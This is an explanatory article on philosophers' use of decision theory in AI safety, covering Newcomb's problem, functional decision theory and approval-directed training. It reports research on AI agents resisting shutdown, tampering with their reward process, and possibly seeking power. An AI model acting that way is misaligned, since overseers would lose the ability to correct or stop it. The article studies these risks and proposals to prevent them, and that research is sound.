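# Decision theory applied to AI safety by philosophers in existential-risk research

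## Decision theory and the research groups that applied it to AI

Decision theory is the formal study of choice when the outcomes are uncertain. Economists and psychologists use it to describe how people actually choose, while philosophers mostly use it to ask how a rational person would. Since about 2017, a fairly small number of philosophers have applied it to artificial intelligence. Many of them worked at or close to research groups in Cambridge, Oxford and Berkeley that study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse of civilisation. They have asked how an advanced AI system would choose and whether engineers can build one that chooses safely. They have also asked how people should decide whether, when and under what rules to build a given system while experts disagree about how likely a disaster is.

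### Acts, states and utilities

Suppose a company tells an AI coding agent to update its customer database. The agent has written a script for the job and has two *acts* open to it. It can run the script on the live database at once, or it can rehearse on a copy first, which takes longer. The script may or may not contain a serious fault, and the agent does not know which. Decision theorists call these two possibilities *states*: ways the world could be, for all the agent knows. An act and a state together fix an *outcome*, and a *utility* is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The numbers here are invented:

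| | Script is sound (probability 95%) | Script is faulty (probability 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run it at once | 10 | −90 |
| Rehearse first | 8 | 6 |

To find the *expected utility* of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*), summing over all states *s*

Running the script at once has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. Rehearsing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.9, so an agent that maximises expected utility rehearses. The better choice depends on the probability of a fault, *p*. Running the script at once is worth 10 − 100*p* and rehearsing is worth 8 − 2*p*, and the two are equal when *p* is about 2%. Below that, an agent with the same values would skip the rehearsal.

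Theorists infer an agent's utilities from its attitude to gambles. Utilities are not amounts of money or pleasure. The 8 in the table means that the agent is indifferent between the certainty of a rehearsed update of a sound script and a gamble with a 98% chance of the best outcome (10) and a 2% chance of the worst (−90). The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every number in the table, or adding five to each, would not change any choice.

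### Three axioms

Why should an agent maximise this quantity and not some other one? The classic answer starts from preferences. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, or axioms, then the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Three of those axioms carry most of the argument about AI. (A fourth, continuity, rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, could ever be worth taking.)

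*Completeness* is the axiom that, of any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, an agent that divides computing time between a drug search and a weather model satisfies completeness if, for any two possible splits, it prefers one or counts them as equally good. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), a paper on designing AI agents that do not resist being switched off, Elliott Thornley defines these attitudes in terms of weak preference, which means finding one option at least as good as another. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X. It is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

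Indifference and a gap look alike from outside because in both cases the agent has no strict preference. A small improvement to one option, such as adding a free hour of computing time to the drug search, can tell them apart. An agent that was indifferent must now prefer the drug search, because any improvement breaks a tie, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference. Preferences with such gaps are called *incomplete preferences*, and much of the later work on AI concerns whether they are a defect or a useful feature.

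*Transitivity* requires that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent choosing a backup provider violates it if it prefers Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Alder. If it has a contract with Alder, it will pay a small fee to switch to Cedar, another to switch to Birch, and a third to return to Alder. It then has the same contract it started with but has paid three fees. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with something worse than it had.

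*Independence* requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to a gamble that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise. Suppose the coding agent would rather finish today than tomorrow, and there is a 50% chance of a power cut that ruins the job whatever it does. It should still prefer the plan that finishes today if the power holds, since the power cut is the same under both plans. Many people break the axiom in experiments, typically when one of the options removes all risk, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake.

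The theorem concerns only the pattern of an agent's choices, so a neural network could satisfy all the axioms without containing a table of utilities. It also doesn't restrict what the agent values. An agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to fill the world with paper clips can both satisfy every axiom, so any argument that advanced AI would be dangerous needs further premises about its goals.

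### Evidence, causes and unknown probabilities

The formula above gives each state a single probability, which is harmless as long as the act neither causes the state nor is a sign of it. Otherwise, theorists disagree about how to evaluate the act. According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about, so only the act's influence on the state counts. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should judge an act by the outcome one would expect on learning that the agent had performed it, so P(*s*) becomes the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. The two theories agree about the database, because choosing to rehearse neither puts faults into the script nor indicates that any are there. They can disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. AI systems may meet that situation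 more often than people do, since developers can copy them and run them in simulation.

In *Decision Theory for AI safety*, a University of Cambridge talk from February 2018, the speaker said that both theories seem to fail in some cases. The speaker compared them with functional decision theory, an alternative from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and found this alternative attractive but underspecified.

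A separate difficulty is where the 5% in the table comes from. If the company has records of a thousand similar scripts, and fifty were faulty, the agent faces what theorists call a decision under *risk*: it does not know what will happen but has good reason to use one particular set of probabilities. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values to use. Suppose nobody has run this kind of script before, and three engineers put the chance of a fault at 0.5%, 5% and 20%. Rehearsing is the better choice only if that chance is above about 2%, so the first engineer would run the script and the other two would rehearse, even though all three share the same utilities and calculate correctly. Averaging their figures requires a weight for each engineer, and they may well disagree about the weights too. One response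 is to use *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability functions instead of a single one. This describes the state of opinion more accurately but leaves open what to do when the best act depends on which function is used, so theorists have proposed special rules for such cases.

Philosophers of existential risk faced the problem of unknown probabilities in climate change before they faced it in AI. Beard and Speikerman (2017), in *Climate Ethics and Climate Economics*, summarised a workshop on the possibility that warming turns out far worse than expected. Nobody knows how probable the worst cases are, so analysts who consider them face a decision under uncertainty as well as one under risk. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, spoke at the workshop about "cluelessness" regarding the consequences of our actions. The problem is harder for AI because researchers have no record of past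 superintelligent machines comparable to the long record of past climates.

### Two uses of the theory

Philosophers have used this apparatus in two different ways. In the first, the agent in the formula is the AI system, and the philosopher wants to predict what it will do or say how engineers should build it. In the second, the agent is a person, a company or a government, and the AI system is part of the uncertain world the agent must act in.

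In *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford group that worked on how to do the most good, called for decision-theoretic models of how individual advanced AI systems would behave and game-theoretic models of how several would interact. The agenda also covers the choices facing the people in charge. Some people who worry about the risks want to pause AI development until they understand them better. Others doubt that a pause would help and would continue development with more effort on safety, while a third group wants to speed up so that the benefits arrive sooner. The institute asked which of these views is right, if any, and how to weigh the risks against the opportunities.

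The completeness axiom has a different role in each setting. For someone predicting the behaviour of future systems, it is an empirical hypothesis that training will produce agents with complete preferences. For an engineer, it is a design option. For a minister deciding on a moratorium, it is a standard of good reasoning, and failing to meet it may be either a fault or an honest response to goods that nobody knows how to compare. An argument that works for one of these roles may not work for another. For instance, a proof that rational agents have complete preferences would not show that trained networks will have them.

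The two uses overlap in places. The Global Priorities Institute listed "the wrong decision theory" among the things we might build into powerful AI and then be unable to change, so a dispute about how people should choose could become a dispute about which decision theory to build into AI. Johanna Thoma, who works mainly on decision theory and has a particular interest in risk aversion, gave a seminar at the institute titled *Risk imposition by artificial agents*. In it, she applied her work to the design of artificial agents whose choices expose people to risk.

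### Constructive decision theory

Thornley (2025) gives the name *constructive decision theory* to the use of ideas from decision theory, especially its simple formal conditions, to design and train artificial agents. He adds it as a third branch to the traditional two, which are descriptive decision theory, about how actual agents behave, and normative decision theory, about how rational agents behave. Constructive decision theory is about how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way.

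He expects this to work because decision theorists from Frank Ramsey in the 1920s to Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey after the Second World War showed that a few innocent-looking conditions on preference can together yield expected utility theory. Perhaps another small set of conditions would make an agent safe to switch off. In *The Shutdown Problem* he expects a solution in which philosophers supply conditions on an agent's preferences and a proof that an agent meeting them can be shut down, and machine-learning engineers help devise a way of training agents to meet them.

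Proofs of the opposite kind are also useful. A theorem may show that any agent satisfying conditions A, B and C will interfere with its own off-switch. A designer who wants an agent that leaves the switch alone then knows that it must violate at least one of these conditions. For each condition, the designer can ask whether training could produce a useful agent that violates it, and whether violating it would help. Thornley's theorems about shutdown have this form. He also counts earlier work by computer scientists as constructive decision theory, including the 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues that posed the shutdown problem.

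This approach assumes that it makes sense to talk about an AI system's beliefs and preferences. Thornley claims only that a system can be modelled as if it had them, which is enough for his purposes. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, acts as though it knows that rooks are worth more than knights and wants to checkmate its opponent. A more serious problem is that a proof that agents with certain preferences are safe does not establish whether a particular trained network has those preferences. Thornley describes deep learning, the method behind today's most capable AI, as an enormous automated process of trial and error, and notes that the engineers who oversee it have little idea what goes on inside the result. Whether a network has the right preferences therefore has to be tested by experiment, which may be harder than proving the theorem.

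Papers in this field use the word "state" in two senses. In machine learning, a state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, such as the position on a chessboard after the tenth move. In decision theory, it is a way the whole world might be, as in the database example. Thornley says in a footnote which sense he means.

### Who took it up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the early groups in this area. In May 2015 it paid for most of *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, a workshop at Newnham College, Cambridge, about agents that can predict their own decisions while still making them. The speakers included the philosophers Alan Hájek and James Joyce and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Stuart Russell. Later meetings followed the same mix of disciplines. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy work and public communication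 over technical research.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge took on its first postdoctoral researchers in September 2015. CSER and the university's School of Arts and Humanities funded a one-day workshop on artificial intelligence, decision theory and severe uncertainty at Trinity College. CSER's notice gives the date as 17 March without a year. It was probably 2017, since the *CSER Quarterly Report April 2017* lists a workshop on decision theory among the events of the preceding winter and spring. Most of the talks were about decision theory in general. Arif Ahmed spoke on discounting the future, Richard Bradley on "Deciding with Confidence", and Catrin Campbell-Moore on risk avoidance and accuracy. Judging by their titles, none of these three talks was about AI.

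A conference series on decision theory and AI also began in 2017, organised by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both in Cambridge, and the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. In its announcement, *Workshop on Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Munich Center pointed to common ground between the two fields and proposed applying decision theory to the safe development of AI. The first meeting ran from 28 to 31 July 2017 at Trinity College, Cambridge. The second, in Munich in July 2018, also covered quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference. The third took place at the Australian National University in Canberra in 2019, jointly with the university's Humanising Machine Intelligence project. Covid prevented a fourth, planned for Peking University in 2020.

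Some of the papers from these meetings went into a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, alongside others from an open call. *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021) introduced the seven contributions. Caspar Oesterheld asked which decision theory an AI system follows when its goal is to score well with an overseer, and Kenny Easwaran classified the problems on which causal and evidential theorists disagree. In work that amounts to constructive decision theory, Tom Everitt and three colleagues asked when a system that learns from rewards would have reason to tamper with the reward process, and described design principles that remove the incentive for two kinds of tampering.

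The most technical paper in the issue, by Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda, links the two uses of the theory. Earlier work had shown that a standard theory of incomplete preferences is equivalent to a theory developed for imprecise probabilities, provided that the set of possible prizes is finite. Zaffalon and Miranda removed that restriction. An engineer who wants an agent to leave some options unranked can therefore use the same mathematics as an adviser who declines to name a single probability, though for very different reasons. The other papers are further from AI safety. One argues that intelligence requires data compression, and another examines what the order of events in time can reveal about causes.

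At Oxford, most of this work took place at the Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018. The institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) covers decision theory in its chapters on the long-term future and on general problems of setting priorities, with entries on risk aversion, causal and non-causal theories, and severe uncertainty. The *Agenda* asks whether our priorities would change if we were averse to risk or to ambiguity (gambles whose probabilities are unknown). It also asks whether the case for concern about the far future rests on small probabilities of enormous effects, and whether expected utility theory handles such probabilities correctly. These questions apply to AI because the feared outcome is extreme and its probability is disputed.

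The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, also brought philosophers into the field through a fellowship. Thornley was one of its philosophy fellows in 2023, according to his University of Oxford page, before he joined the Global Priorities Institute later that year. The journal *Philosophical Studies* began regularly publishing work in the field, including Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* in 2023. Thornley's shutdown paper and David Thorstad's critique of the idea of runaway machine intelligence appeared there online in 2024 and in print in 2025.

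Both Oxford institutes have since closed. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The faculty had earlier told the institute to stop hiring and raising funds, and Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported that the faculty had not made its reasons public. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. The publication list in its *History of GPI* includes, under risks from AI, at least six items that apply decision theory to the choices of AI systems. Three of those six were still working papers, including Thornley's main proposals for agents that accept shutdown. Some of the arguments have had more scrutiny on internet forums than from journal referees.

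Both Cambridge centres now belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, launched in 2023, which still listed them among its three research centres in September 2026. The Oxford researchers have continued their work elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, which supports work on the dangers of AI, lists Thornley as a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he and his co-authors have trained simple agents to satisfy his conditions and are scaling up the experiments. His page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists posts up to July 2026, including *Risk-Averse AIs*, which the research group Forethought posted that June. It discusses another of his projects, training AI systems to dislike risk so that a system with bad goals would consider an attempt to seize power too risky.

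## Newcomb's problem and the decision theory a trained AI follows

Causal and evidential decision theory agree about nearly all everyday choices. The best-known case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise, so the agent can no longer affect what is in it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a predictor who has been right 99% of the time, and they let dollars stand for utilities.

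| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An agent following evidential decision theory uses the probability that the box is full given each choice:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent following evidential decision theory therefore takes one box. An agent following causal decision theory takes both, because it reasons that the million is either there or not. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either state, so it *dominates* one-boxing. Whatever probability *p* the agent gives to the box being full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

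The disagreement remains even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability *q*, the evidential agent takes one box whenever 1,000,000*q* > 1,001,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*, which simplifies to *q* > 50.05%. With a predictor who is right 51% of the time, one-boxing has an evidential value of 510,000 and two-boxing 491,000.

One-boxers usually get a million dollars and two-boxers a thousand, which many people take as proof that one-boxing is right. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing, but it does badly in the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, almost always, a fatal cancer. An agent following evidential decision theory refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, although refusing does nothing for its health, while an agent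 following causal decision theory smokes. Some defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares note, however, that a version of the theory repaired in this way also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Software that others can copy and read

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that Newcomb's problem is easy to set up for software, since a predictor only has to run a copy of the program. Successful programs also exist in many copies, and a program interacting with its own copy is in much the same position as the agent in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld thought that copies of 2019 software might interact only in rigid, pre-programmed ways, but he expected the problem to become practically important in the longer term, as systems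 came to decide more autonomously.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. An agent using causal decision theory gives some probability *p* to the other's cooperating. Its expected score is then 2*p* if it cooperates and 2*p* + 1 if it defects, so it defects. Its copy reasons identically, and each scores 1 when both could have scored 2. Cooperators also do better when the match is inexact. Against an opponent that makes the same choice 90% of the time, they score 1.8 on average and defectors score 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could be in this position with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and might predict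 it with about that accuracy.

"Toward Idealized Decision Theory" concludes that neither of the standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, is good enough for an advanced AI system, and it supports this with a blackmail case against each. In both cases, an AI system has grown rich on the stock market, and an honest researcher has read its source code and can predict it perfectly.

In the example used against evidential theory, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends a message demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it would lose only $100 million,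 while refusing would mean losing $150 million. It pays, although paying has no effect on whether the scandal happened. An agent that always pays when it gets the message loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases, an average of $0.6 million.

The case against causal decision theory uses a threat. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost both her and the agent at least $150 million, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million within a day. She is cautious and will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher knows this, so she releases the virus. She would not have released it if she had expected the agent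 to refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein show that an intelligent causal agent able to rewrite itself would only partly correct the flaw. Before anyone copies it, such an agent will change its own code so that it cooperates with the copy, because the change causes the copy to cooperate too. After it has been copied, it will refuse to make the same change, because it regards the copy's behaviour as out of its control. For the same reason, anyone who has its original source code can still blackmail it. The blackmailer bases her prediction on the old code, so the agent's resolving now never to pay has no causal effect on that prediction. Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential agents are similarly unstable. If they are right, developers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system.

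### Functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein describe two repairs, which they trace to the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. First, the agent should choose a whole policy (a rule giving an act for each thing it might observe) and stick to it, refusing the blackmailer even after seeing the virus. Second, it should consider logical connections, such as identical programs giving identical outputs, an idea that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached independently. Yudkowsky and Soares developed these ideas into *functional decision theory*. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results, given that the same output occurs wherever something computes that function.

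Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's accurate model of it are like the two calculators. When the agent imagines taking one box, it must also imagine the model taking one box, so the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. When it imagines taking both, the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty. The agent therefore takes one box. It still smokes in the lesion problem, because the lesion does not model the agent's decision, so the agent can hold the risk of cancer fixed. Neither of the standard theories, in its usual form, leads an agent to make both choices.

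### Objections and replies

Academic decision theorists have received functional decision theory poorly. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reports that he refereed a paper on the theory for a journal and recommended major revisions, and that the editors rejected it. His simplest objection uses another case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theorists refuse to pay because, they argue, people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you have already received the threat.

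The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point more forcefully in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and you will never face another predictor. An agent following functional decision theory takes the left box and dies. MacAskill argues that this violates a principle any decision theory should respect, that an agent who knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the one with the best outcome.

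The natural reply, in the spirit of Soares and Fallenstein, is to compare policies. Someone who would take the right box whatever she sees always pays $100, while someone who would take the left box pays nothing but dies in one case in a trillion trillion. Judged before the prediction is made, taking the left box is the better policy unless death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. MacAskill answers that this evaluates the wrong thing. One can evaluate acts, dispositions or decision procedures, and a good disposition can lead to a bad act. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares switch between these when they claim that their theory "gets the most utility".

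Schwarz makes a related complaint about how performance is measured. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who follow causal decision theory do better, but over whole lifetimes, purely selfish agents who follow functional decision theory may do better because they receive fewer threats. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) similarly criticizes the wider debate because many theorists have strong opinions about the best theory for Newcomb's problem but do not specify an objective measure of performance.

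The lifetime measure seems right for an engineer, who chooses a disposition and not a single act. Schwarz concedes this, but adds that the best theory would still depend on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents that follow functional decision theory. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory but has different values, such as one that cares about others and so would cooperate with its twin, or one proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer. Both would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says this situation practically never arises in a world like ours. He and Oesterheld differ most on this point, since Oesterheld expects such situations to become practically important for software with many copies.

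Commenters on Schwarz's post raise two objections. The first is that a perfect predictor would never blackmail an agent that refuses, so the embarrassing cases are impossible. Schwarz answers that he meant predictors who are very reliable but fallible. The second is that you cannot tell whether you are the real victim or only the version of you in the predictor's mind, and if you are that version, refusing prevents the real threat. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real. A person can reasonably say so, but the claim would be harder to justify for a program whose developers often run it in simulation.

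Other objections concern whether the theory is well defined. To evaluate a choice it will not make, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and Schwarz knows of no good model of how to reason from such a supposition. MacAskill adds that whether two machines compute the same function may be a matter of interpretation. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes a different function if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function if the convention there is reversed.

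MacAskill also argues that most predictors would not run the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone comes from. Functional decision theory would treat this as only a correlation, like the lesion, so the agent would take both boxes. One response, which MacAskill credits to Abram Demski, is to accept that result. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's motivation, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The objection is weaker for AI systems, because their developers can run the same program. Even then, the problem of impossible suppositions remains, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat it as open.

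### Points of intervention

In *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories*, Easwaran sorts the problems by their payoff table and by the causal structure that correlates acts with states. He sorts the theories by their *point of intervention*, the place in the causal chain whose effects count when we judge whether a choice is rational. Some theories have more than one such point.

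In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent's disposition and fills the box accordingly, and the disposition later produces the act. If we imagine changing only the act, the contents of the box stay the same and two-boxing wins, but if we imagine changing the disposition, the contents change too and one-boxing wins. In the lesion problem, smoking wins whether we change the act or the disposition, because neither change removes the lesion. This also helps explain why a causal agent rewrites itself before the copying but not after it. Its point of intervention moves forward in time as it acts, so it can no longer change what the predictor has already examined.

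In the paper's abstract, Easwaran raises the possibility that different notions of rationality are all relevant and inherently in conflict. If so, the bomb case has no single answer, because taking the left box is part of the best disposition but is also a terrible act. This would be uncomfortable for philosophers who want one theory of rational choice, but less of a problem for an engineer, who can ask which disposition to build without deciding whether every resulting act is rational.

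### Predicting one's own choice

In Newcomb's problem, someone else predicts what the agent will do. The 2015 Cambridge workshop that MIRI funded was about whether an agent can also predict its own choice while it is still deciding. This matters for evidential decision theory, which uses probabilities conditional on an act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a deterministic program is certain it will two-box, then one-boxing has probability zero, and under the usual definition, a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined.

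Some philosophers hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that while you are deciding whether to do something, you cannot have a meaningful degree of belief that you will do it. Hájek rejects this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and tries to rebut the main arguments for it. Liu and Price (2018) replied to him, and in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) they argue that much of the dispute is about words.

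Liu and Price begin with Frank Ramsey, who measured degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. Suppose you are deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket, and someone tries to measure your belief that you will buy it by offering you a side bet that pays $5 if you do. Your response doesn't show how likely you think you are to buy the ticket, because you control the outcome. The bet just makes the ticket $5 more attractive. On Ramsey's way of measuring belief, then, you have no degree of belief about the act you are now considering, although you can have one about your acts next week. The model can easily be extended so that this conclusion fails. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant on his phone that predicts his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If the assistant counts as part of the agent, the combined agent does have a probability for its own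 current choice.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, seems to disagree with Ramsey. He thinks that deliberating agents must have beliefs about what they will do, but that these beliefs are self-fulfilling and that agents may ignore any earlier evidence about how they are likely to act. Liu and Price argue that Joyce calls a belief what Ramsey would call an intention, and that the two otherwise agree. On both views, an agent making up its mind learns what it will do by deciding. Liu and Price explain this by what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider the weather and not your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are about to do, you consider what is worth doing.

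This helps evidential theory with its problem about impossible acts. An agent that is still deliberating is not entitled to treat its past record as settling what it will do, so it has no evidence that rules out one-boxing. Ramsey also thought that an agent can have a degree of belief in an outcome given an act without having one in the act itself, which removes the division by zero. It is less clear how far this applies to AI systems, because a system with a module for forecasting its own outputs looks more like the man together with his phone.

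### The agent's theory and the overseer's theory

Even if philosophers agreed on the right decision theory, engineers would need to know which one their methods produce. Oesterheld worked this out for *approval-directed agents*, which choose the act they expect an overseer (a person or a program) to score highest. He uses these agents as a model of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, with the reward function as the overseer.

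The overseer wants the score to reflect the utility *U* of what happens in the world. She knows the agent's act *a* and may have an observation *o* of the results. She can calculate the score *R* in either of two ways:

Evidential overseer: *R* = E[*U* | *a*, *o*]

Causal overseer: *R* = E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*]

Here E is the expected value. The notation do(*a*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that we imagine setting the act from outside, which cuts its links to whatever caused it. The agent in turn can maximise E[*R* | *a*], as an evidential agent would, or E[*R* | do(*a*)], as a causal agent would. The system therefore contains two decision theories, which may differ.

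Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem, both with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In the first, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has made. Once she has seen $1,000 or $1,000,000, knowing the act adds nothing to her estimate, so both formulas give the same score and only the agent's decision theory, not hers, affects the choice. An evidential agent expects a score of 900,000 from one box and 101,000 from two, so it takes one. A causal agent regards the boxes' contents as fixed and takes both.

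The proof uses the law of total expectation, under which you cannot expect new evidence to move your estimate in a particular direction. The agent does not know what the overseer will see, so it averages over the possibilities. For an evidential agent, the average of E[*U* | *a*, *o*] is E[*U* | *a*], so the agent behaves as though it were maximising *U* directly using evidential decision theory. The same reasoning holds for a causal agent, with do(*a*) in place of *a*.

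In the second version nobody observes the money, because someone secretly invests it in things that the designer values. The overseer has only the act to go on. If she is an evidential theorist, she gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, and now even a causal agent takes one box, because its act really does cause the score. If she is a causal theorist who thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two, and even an evidential agent takes both. The four combinations come out as follows:

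| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

A causal overseer who sees only the act agrees that, after the agent has taken one box, the best estimate of its earnings is 900,000. But if she awards that score, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To get the behaviour she wants, she has to award scores she knows are inaccurate.

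Oesterheld recommends that designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory have her award the score before she learns the outcome. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she considers both the act and its results, designers need to align both her decision theory and the AI's.

The result holds for single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and follows one of the two theories. For simplicity, Oesterheld leaves out purely logical connections between copies of an agent, although copies are one of his reasons for thinking the subject is practical. He says the results carry over if the causal diagram includes the shared program's output as a common cause of the copies' actions.

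### Trial and error, and language models

Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning. A simple argument suggests evidential decision theory. Suppose an agent repeats whichever choice has earned it the most, and it faces a 99% accurate predictor many times. One-boxing will earn it about $990,000 each time on average and two-boxing about $11,000, so it will settle on one-boxing without reasoning about causation.

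But the argument assumes that the prediction follows the agent's actual choice on each occasion. Suppose the agent still chooses partly at random, as learning systems do while they explore, and the predictor knows only the odds. If the agent one-boxes 70% of the time, the predictor fills the box 70% of the time, regardless of what the agent chooses in a given round. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more on average, so the agent learns to do it more often. As it does, the predictor fills the box less often, and the agent ends up with close to $1,000 a round. The same learning rule can thus lead to either choice, depending on whether the predictor knows the actual choice or only the odds. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, including Oesterheld, study theoretically how algorithms that learn the value of each act behave in such settings. They note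 that the reinforcement-learning literature had largely ignored these problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem as an example in which both causal and evidential agents misrepresent the causal structure of their environment.

The most direct way to test which decision theory a language model follows is to ask it. In 2024 Oesterheld and several colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for this purpose. The models of that year are now out of date, and written answers are weak evidence of how a model would act. Its training data includes decades of philosophers' arguments for each side, so it could argue for one-boxing and still defect against a copy of itself.

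When human raters score a model's answer to an imaginary dilemma, they see only the choice, as in the right-hand column of the table, and no actual payout. If Oesterheld's result carries over to this kind of training, the model's answer will follow the raters' decision theory. The same model might choose differently after training on tasks where the score depends on the money it actually makes, so a good test would include both kinds of task.

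## Whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility and seek power

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about which probabilities an agent should use, but both assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which a trained AI system might not do. According to a well-known argument, however, capable systems will end up maximising expected utility whatever their designers intended, because others could exploit any system that didn't. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro sketched this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it.

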